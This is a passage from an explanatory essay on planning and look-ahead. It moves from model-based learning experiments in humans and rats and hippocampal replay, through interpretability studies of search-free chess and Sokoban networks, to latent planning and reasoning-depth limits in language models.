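- for B: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 60% = 57%.

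She should switch to B, even though A has just been followed by a win. The two strategies agree after common transitions and disagree after rare ones:

| What happened after the choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat it | More likely to repeat it |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, win | More likely | Less likely |
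| Rare transition, no win | Less likely | More likely |

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both patterns. Brain scans showed that activity in the lower part of the striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as the choices did. The researchers had expected this activity to follow only model-free prediction errors. The result is evidence against two wholly separate systems that compete for control, but the brain could still use both kinds of computation.

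Later studies have found the same mixture. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), people with alcohol use disorder had an average planning weight of 0.63, on a scale from 0 (purely model-free choice) to 1 (purely model-based choice).

### Habits that look like plans, and the reverse

With enough practice, someone could do well at this task without planning. A always leads mainly to X and B mainly to Y, so a player can learn two rules, choosing A when X has been giving rewards and B when Y has. After a rare transition from A to Y and a win, the second rule favours B, as planning would. Like Pengi's rules, these work without any prediction. Simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) show that under certain conditions model-free strategies can look model-based.

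One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A begins to lead mainly to Y. A player who follows the fixed rules then ends up in the wrong state, while a planner can recalculate once she notices the change. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used this version of the task.

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that people who seem partly model-free may be planning with a wrong idea of how the task works. Someone who believes that one of the pictures is unlucky, for example, will avoid it after a loss because of that belief, not out of habit. When they gave people fuller instructions, with a story that explained the rare transitions, choices looked almost entirely model-based. A figure such as 0.63 may therefore partly measure how well people understood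 the instructions.

People also have little to gain from planning in this task. The payoffs of X and Y can differ by at most 50 percentage points, and because of the 70:30 transitions, those of A and B can differ by at most 20. The gap is usually much smaller. In simulations, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found that planners did no better on this task than model-free learners. So a person who doesn't plan here may be able to but see no reason to.

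*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found that people with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex searched less deeply than others in the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate planning depth. On a version of the two-step task, the patients did not differ from the comparison groups because none of the groups showed signs of planning, so that task alone would not have revealed the impairment.

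### Storing where each state leads

All these tests assume that a solver either works out consequences afresh or stores a value that ignores them. In 1993 Dayan described something in between, the *successor representation*. A solver that uses it stores how often it expects to visit every other state after leaving the present one. To value a state, it multiplies each expected number of visits by the current reward there and adds up the results:

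V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits usually counting for less. R(s′) is the reward in s′, and the sum runs over all states s′.

A simple example has three rooms in a row. A rat that enters room A always goes on to B and then to C, where it finds food worth 10. The rat has stored the expectation that entering A leads to one visit each to A, B and C, so A is worth 10 (ignoring any discount for delay). Two things then change, and the rat doesn't discover either change by walking in from A.

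In the first, the experimenter puts the rat straight into C, where the food has gone bad, and the rat updates the reward for C to zero. It still expects to visit C once from A, so the value of A correctly falls to zero at once.

In the second, the food stays good but the experimenter puts the rat into B and locks the door to C. The rat learns that B is now a dead end. But its expectations for A are stored separately and include a visit to C, so it still values A at 10. It has to walk from A into B again, perhaps several times, before that value falls. A planner would combine what it knows about A leading to B and B leading nowhere, and immediately value A at zero.

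| How the rat values room A | At first | After the food in C spoils | After the door from B to C locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successor representation | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Planning step by step | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This amortises the prediction but not the evaluation. A rat can therefore pass Adams and Dickinson's test without searching, because it can store the expectation that pressing leads to pellets. Stored expectations can also explain latent learning. A rat that wanders through a maze for ten days can store where each turning tends to lead, and use those expectations as soon as food appears. Since the expectations depend on how the rat moved about, its behaviour before the food arrived should affect what it learns, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) develops this kind of account.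 *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) argues more generally that the kind of trial-and-error learning that produces stored values can also produce flexible choices if it works with expected future states.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people on both kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward, and said which opening picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, without the opening pictures. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places. In others the rewards stayed the same, but each middle picture now led to the other's final picture. Either change should reverse a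 planner's preference between the opening pictures.

People shifted their preferences after both changes, but more after the rewards were swapped than after the connections were. Pure planning predicts equal shifts, and a pure successor representation predicts no shift when the connections change. A mixture of the two fitted the results. People also took longer to answer after the connections had changed, perhaps because they had to work out more of the answer when asked.

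Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether people are simply slower to learn about connections than about rewards. People moved through the rooms of a castle and chose their own route. One condition added a large new reward behind a door that they had previously had reason to ignore. They discovered it by starting in the room next to that door, so only a reward had changed. But the best route from the entrance now ended in a different place, so a solver that had stored where its old route led would choose wrongly. People changed their first move about as rarely as when the connections changed, and less often than after a simple change of reward. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to revise where a choice leads.

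### Sequences in the hippocampus

Behavioural tests infer look-ahead from choices, but neuroscientists have also looked for it directly, mainly in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can record many of these cells at once to estimate which place the hippocampus is representing, even when the animal is somewhere else.

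Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at a time in four rats. The rats searched a two-metre-square arena for liquid chocolate, which could appear in any of 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well and an unpredictable well that the rats had to hunt for. The home well changed each day, and for the first 19 trials of a day, the rat set off for home from a well it had not started from before.

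When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. Each sequence lasted about a tenth of a second and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. If the rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including during those first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to follow that route. They also matched the rat's future path better than the direction it was facing, so they weren't simply representing whatever was in front of it.

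This is good evidence of look-ahead as defined here, though the recordings couldn't establish that the sequences affected the rats' choices. It is weaker evidence of search, because the rats may not have evaluated the routes. Earlier recordings had found place-cell activity sweeping ahead of rats at forks in a maze, which might help them compare routes. But the model in *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) produces sequences towards a goal through the interaction of its cells with a memory of that goal. These sequences can follow new routes over familiar ground, although the model doesn't store individual routes. A solver can therefore produce a new route without comparing several and choosing the best.

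Pfeiffer and Foster also noted that their arena had no barriers, so a rat that knew where home was could run straight there. John Widloski and Foster later added movable barriers and found that the sequences changed to go round them, which is harder to explain as a simple bias towards the goal.

*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports that after rats saw food arriving in a part of a maze they had not yet been allowed to enter, their place cells fired during rest in sequences that corresponded to that part. The sequences did not appear for a similar part without food. The paper's reviewers were wary of calling these sequences planned paths, because as many ran backwards as forwards.

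### Switching the hippocampus off

To find out whether animals need this activity, researchers can temporarily silence the hippocampus with a drug called muscimol. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, adapted the two-step task for rats, which chose by poking their noses into ports. The trained rats' choices closely matched those expected from planning, but matched them less closely when the researchers silenced the upper part of the hippocampus. Vikbladh and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, tested patients with hippocampal damage and concluded that planning and memory for places depend on a common part of the hippocampus.

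The rats needed a lot of training, which could produce the habits that Akam and colleagues warned about. Damage to a brain region can also disrupt planning without stopping the animal from looking ahead when it chooses. The review *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* (2021) explains that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, reduces rats' model-based choices on the same task. But *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) concluded that the values represented in this region help rats learn from outcomes and do not directly guide their next choice.

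*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues, 2023) poses the most serious challenge to the view that hippocampal sequences are plans rats need to find their way. Duszkiewicz and colleagues trained rats on a close copy of Pfeiffer and Foster's task and then used a drug to silence much of the hippocampus. The rats still found their way home almost as well as before. The drug was working, since the same dose badly impaired rats that had to remember the position of a hidden platform in a pool of water. So rats can take a new route to a known goal without the hippocampal activity that seems to trace it beforehand. Duszkiewicz and colleagues raise the possibility that other parts of the brain compute the route and the hippocampus only receives the result. The rats may also have kept track of their direction and distance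 from home as they moved, which requires no search in an open arena.

### How new were these problems?

The experiments provide good evidence that animals and people can use a fact about outcomes that they learned separately from the action, but it is harder to say whether they search to do so. The best behavioural evidence of search is that people partly adjust their choices when connections in the middle of a sequence change, since neither stored values nor stored expectations about what follows the starting point can explain that. But during a pause, the brain might update its expectations by replaying what it has learned, and then choose by looking them up. In that case, the search would have happened after the change but before the person had to choose.

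The problems are also only slightly novel. Adams's rats faced a familiar lever and a familiar pellet, and only the value of the pellet had changed. In the two-step task, the experimenter supplies both opening options, so people never have to think of one. A planner can evaluate the options with a few multiplications. Most of these tasks also repeat the same choice many times, so a learner can replace planning with a rule. Researchers can run similar tests on AI systems, but those tests would have the same limits.

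Pfeiffer and Foster's rats come closer to solving a new problem each time, but their 36 wells allow only 1,260 pairs of start and goal, and the rule "head for home" covers every pair that ends at the home well. A better test of whether animals need search would be to add unfamiliar walls to the arena and silence the suspected planning regions before the rat has found a way round them. If the rat could then reach its goal across open ground but not around the walls, that would suggest it needs those regions specifically for problems its stored responses don't cover.

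## Game-playing networks that run no search program

Neuroscientists testing whether a rat needs to look ahead have to silence a whole region of its brain, which may also disturb other functions. Experiments on artificial networks can be much more precise, because researchers can read every number a network computes and change just one. They can also remove the search program, as Silver and colleagues did when they had AlphaGo Zero's network play alone. That network had been trained to guide a search, but other researchers have since trained networks to play as well as possible without one.

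### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing roughly 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, they used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor about 24 years.

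They then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates from the position and the move alone. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, a small program has the network score each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

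| Player | Search program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

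The network solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. Each puzzle has one clearly best line, and solving it requires finding every move. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have memorised the answers. It was still much weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, against which it would score about one point in every twelve games by the usual Elo formula.

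Some of its weaknesses come from receiving only the current position as input. It can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. If several moves look certain to win, it may switch between plans and never finish the game. In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves, so the system that earned the rating used some search. Strong players who studied its games found that it often sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage, and that most of its losses to other programs came from one tactical blunder per game.

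Scoring every legal move is a small step towards search, since the program compares all the options. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks that output a move directly. With the same amount of training data, these were about 250 points weaker, possibly because a best move carries less information than a chance of winning. A third version tried each move on the board and used the network to score the resulting position. This version searched one move deep but played no better than the one that scored moves directly.

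### What the missing program leaves open

A network can search internally without running a search program. The circuit for the hash game in an earlier section searched every possible ending in a single pass. A chess network might use its early layers to work out a move and later layers to work out what follows. Or it might have learned a very large number of rules for recognizing good positions.

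Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of a set of puzzles, while those with eight, sixteen and thirty-two all solved about 80%. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a deeper network could carry a search further. But extra layers also help a network build complicated patterns out of simple ones, so this result doesn't show whether the deeper networks were searching.

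Some of what chess networks do looks more like recognition than search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), on a later network from the Leela project, includes a position with a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break. The network picks the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the position as level. A short search would help little here, because one side stays ahead in material and the position barely changes.

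### Changing one square inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, to find out what happens between input and output. At every layer, the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

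Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a player could hardly solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept those that the full network got right, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

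They then carried out causal interventions of a kind called *activation patching*.

1. They made a small change to the puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.
2. They ran the network on both the original and the altered position and recorded its internal numbers.
3. They ran it on the original again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered position.
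4. They measured how far the network's probability for the correct move fell.

If the probability falls sharply, the network must have depended on something stored on that square. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding those they expected to matter. That average effect would cut 50% only to about 37%.

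A second set of interventions traced how the information travels. Leela, like other transformers, has parts called *attention heads*, which in its case pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one link to zero had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or lower. Removing it typically had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

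Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from the square where it would land. The probability fell by a similarly large amount in 60% of the puzzles they tried. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network was computing what the piece would attack from that square.

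They also trained a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts information from a network's internal numbers. Given the square of the first move, it identified the landing square of the third move 92% of the time. A similar probe on a network with random weights was right only 15% of the time. The interventions can show that the network uses the information the probe finds, which a probe alone can't.

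Together, the results are strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead, so it is a poor example of strong play without look-ahead. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead too, but Jenner and colleagues did not examine it.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" does not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Its experiments used unusually difficult puzzles, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence of look-ahead was weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with alternatives.

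### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, which are the player's third and fourth. Interventions on the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes could identify the square of the seventh move only occasionally, though more often than in a network with random weights. Cruz takes this to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

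The look-ahead was also uneven. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. If all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz found signs that the network processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, but the mechanism seems to vary with the type of position, as one would expect if look-ahead had developed from many learned habits.

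Changing the square of a separate reply by the opponent had little direct effect in either study, even though probes found some information about those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been obvious. Any useful search in chess has to consider replies, so this part of the network's calculation remains unclear.

Cruz studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles and found that the network represents more than one. When he disrupted the squares that one line depended on, the network often chose the other. This is closer to search than following a single line. But weakening one option would leave the other ranked highest however the network had scored them, so the result doesn't show that it compares predicted outcomes.

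Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a newer Leela network handles competing moves. They broke its calculations into thousands of simpler components, or *features*, such as one that is active on squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two top-ranked moves in a position, they found the 100 features that mattered most. The two lists shared about 13 features on average, but only about three when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to process different moves largely separately and in parallel. A search could work like this, but so could a collection of rules that each score one kind of move.

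In the position that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and preferred a pawn capture, at 36%. It did take some consequences into account. When Lin and colleagues changed its internal numbers as if an enemy rook defended h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9%. Yet removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised it to 92%. A solver that reliably checked the result of each move would have found the checkmate by looking one move ahead.

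### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They made it choose a move from what it had computed by a given layer, skipping the layers after it. Its rating rose slowly to about 1,120 by layer 11 (counting from zero), then jumped to 2,268 by the final layer. In many puzzles, however, the network favoured the right move partway through and a wrong one at the end. The researchers collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*. In about 46% of them, the correct line ended in checkmate.

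They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The square of the third move was still unusually important, and a probe could find it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The look-ahead therefore seemed to work, but something later in the network outweighed it. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

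To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a change in the network's activity that would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding this change at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

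The recovery is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of these mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the network had already worked out the answers, because a push towards aggressive moves would help it solve puzzles full of sacrifices even if it had not. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. The interventions on future squares are better evidence that look-ahead contributed to the forgotten solutions.

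Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win. For each of the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97% of these puzzles, the second output rated the position after the correct move higher. A program that tried both moves and compared the ratings would nearly always have chosen correctly. So in these puzzles the network looks ahead, but it falls short of search over consequences because it doesn't choose moves by its best evaluation of their results.

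Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move, as AlphaZero's does. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits, so the training goal doesn't explain the mistakes. They suggest that cautious play worked well in the games the network trained on and carried over to rare positions where it was a mistake.

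### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The closest thing to a complete search inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing game whose theoretical difficulty makes a compact policy unlikely. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it by rewarding success, without giving them a search program or a built-in world model. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning they applied the same layers repeatedly and carried information from one step to the next.

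Guez and colleagues made a trained network wait for a few steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing, and it then solved more of the harder levels. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later found that such a network often makes pointless moves at the start of a level, and makes fewer of them if it gets extra steps first. It seems to have learned to use these moves to gain time to compute. We would expect this of a planner, although slow recognition could also benefit from extra time.

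In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the network's plans directly. They trained probes on its activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes that the network went on to follow. When the researchers wrote different routes into the network's activity, it tended to follow those instead. They thought the plans formed in a way that strongly resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

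Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out part of the mechanism. Certain groups of units each represent a push in one direction, and strong activity at a square means the network plans to push a box that way from there. The connections between these units extend a route one square at a time according to how boxes move, so they contain part of a world model. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route grow. When routes compete, the one with stronger activity survives, so activity strength works somewhat like an evaluation.

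This network generates candidate routes, predicts where pushes lead and discards routes that don't work. A textbook search would simulate the whole board after every push, but this network handles each box separately. It is still good evidence that training can produce something close to search when nobody has built it in, as Hubinger and colleagues had argued it might. It doesn't show that a network must search to play Sokoban well.

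Researchers have shown that the Sokoban and Leela networks both represent future moves and use them to choose a move. In Sokoban, researchers have also partly traced how one candidate route replaces another. They have not shown that Leela's network generates many lines of play and chooses among them by the value of the resulting positions.

### How the networks cope with unusual positions

Most of the chess positions in these studies came from ordinary games, so they were new to the networks but not very strange. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested stranger ones in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the same Stockfish data as Ruoss and colleagues, but had it output a move directly. Before training, they removed from the data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at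 the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

| Type of position | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one kind than normal | 97% | 30% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96% | 23% |
| Two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights | 90% | 2% |

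The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to boards unlike any it had seen, which supports the idea that learned responses can generalise by combining familiar parts. It had much more trouble choosing good moves on those boards. The third row understates its skill, because an opening position has several good moves, and the network chose one of Stockfish's top five there 66% of the time. The near-total failure in the last row is harder to explain this way.

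Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions. On Lichess, where its opponents included people, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and remembered openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. If so, an unfamiliar start handicapped both the network and its human opponents, but not Stockfish.

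Ruoss and colleagues had found a larger drop on Lichess with their smallest network, which had 9 million parameters. It was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, mostly or entirely against other programs. Both comparisons are rough because the opponents varied. The tournament is better evidence, and it fits the mixed view's prediction that search becomes more valuable as positions become less familiar.

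The hardest test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network had trained only on standard chess, and it finished last, behind five weakened versions of a program that searches. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black, where it had its usual pieces but a new goal. It won only 31 of 250 as White, where it still had to give checkmate but started with nothing except pawns. A learned habit of capturing pieces probably helped it as Black. Mészáros and colleagues didn't examine the network's internals, so it could have failed as White because it didn't look ahead, or because it looked ahead and misjudged what it found.

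## Planning inside language models

Most language models are transformers, like the chess networks. A chess network has to answer in one forward pass, but a language model can write thousands of words before it answers. It runs a separate forward pass for each word, or piece of a word, and each pass can draw on everything written so far.

### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer can process all the words in its input at the same time, but each layer uses the output of the layer before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can depend on one another in sequence.

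Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a written list gives the swaps to make, such as "second and fourth". A person would follow the ball through the list one swap at a time. A transformer could take fewer steps by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results. A list of 1,000 swaps becomes 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement that shows where the ball ends up. A million swaps take twenty rounds. But a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of rounds, so some lists will be too long for it. Theorists have shown that no other method would let it handle lists of every length, provided that a widely held conjecture about computation is true.

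Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it helps a transformer to write down intermediate steps. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, no pass has to handle more than one swap. They proved that a transformer can follow any process of this kind if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If it gets only one extra step each time the input doubles in length, it gains very little. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

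Experimental results are consistent with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like the cup game, especially for networks with few layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on tasks whose steps must be done in order. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a model trained to answer school maths problems scored 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it didn't.

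A network can still search within a single forward pass by examining many options in parallel, as the circuit for the hash game does, but its number of layers limits how far it can follow each one. The theorems don't give this limit for any particular model, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how far ahead real models look.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet is easier to write if the writer has already chosen its last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when writing such lines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its researchers had expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought.

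Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's calculations into features to see how it chose this line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started writing the second line.

The researchers then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other word had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's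 verdant green". The earlier words suit the new ending, so the model didn't just add "green" to the line it would otherwise have written.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or their method may have missed the plans, since it gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Choosing an ending and writing towards it is look-ahead, but search over consequences would also require the model to predict what line each candidate would produce and compare the results, which they didn't show.

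### A stricter definition

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed two conditions that a model must meet before anyone credits it with unwritten planning for a word:

- *Forward planning*: something inside the model represents the word and causes the model to produce it later.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

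Reading a future word from a network's activity doesn't establish either condition. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the later numbers even though the model hasn't planned anything. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to predict the next word, "is".

In the simplest test, five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. On a similar test, some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are" instead of "there is".

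In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it chose the article. Switching such features off made the model worse at choosing "an". Raising them to five times their usual strength fixed many sentences that models had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have part of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features directly make "an" more likely. When they held all other features fixed, changing the "accountant" features had much less effect, so the plan seems to work largely through intermediate features that select the article.

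Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. Even the largest model rarely planned several words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage this. During training, the text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, so the model never has to continue from its own bad choice.

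In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In every model, they could change the rhyme, and the words before it changed too. When they hid the first line and the final word, the models could often still guess the intended rhyme from the remaining words. They concluded that this sort of planning is universal.

However, most of their models responded strongly only to changes at the last word of the first line. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its representation may just change the sound that the model later uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by swapping the activity at the line break between couplets with different rhymes. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. In that model, the best swap changed the rhyme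 63% of the time. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, still relied on the last word of the first line. These figures come from only five pairs of couplets, but the contrast between the models was large.

### How many steps a model can take without writing

Picking a rhyme or an article is a familiar problem that requires little more than deciding on one word in advance. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle that let them control how many steps a model had to take before answering.

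The model sees a shuffled list of connections, such as 3–8, 2–9, 7–5, 8–1, 7–3, 5–2, and must name the first stop after 7 on the path from 7 to 1. Tracing the path back from 1 leads to 8, then 3, then 7, so the answer is 3. The other branch from 7 goes through 5 and 2 and ends at 9.

All the branches are equally long and the numbers are random, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing the connections between the start and the target. Longer branches add more steps of the same kind. The models had to answer immediately, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning. They left out two-step puzzles because the answer in those connects directly to the target, so a model could find it with a single lookup.

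Some of the models were *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on this task. Each was fine-tuned on puzzles of a single length, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
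| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

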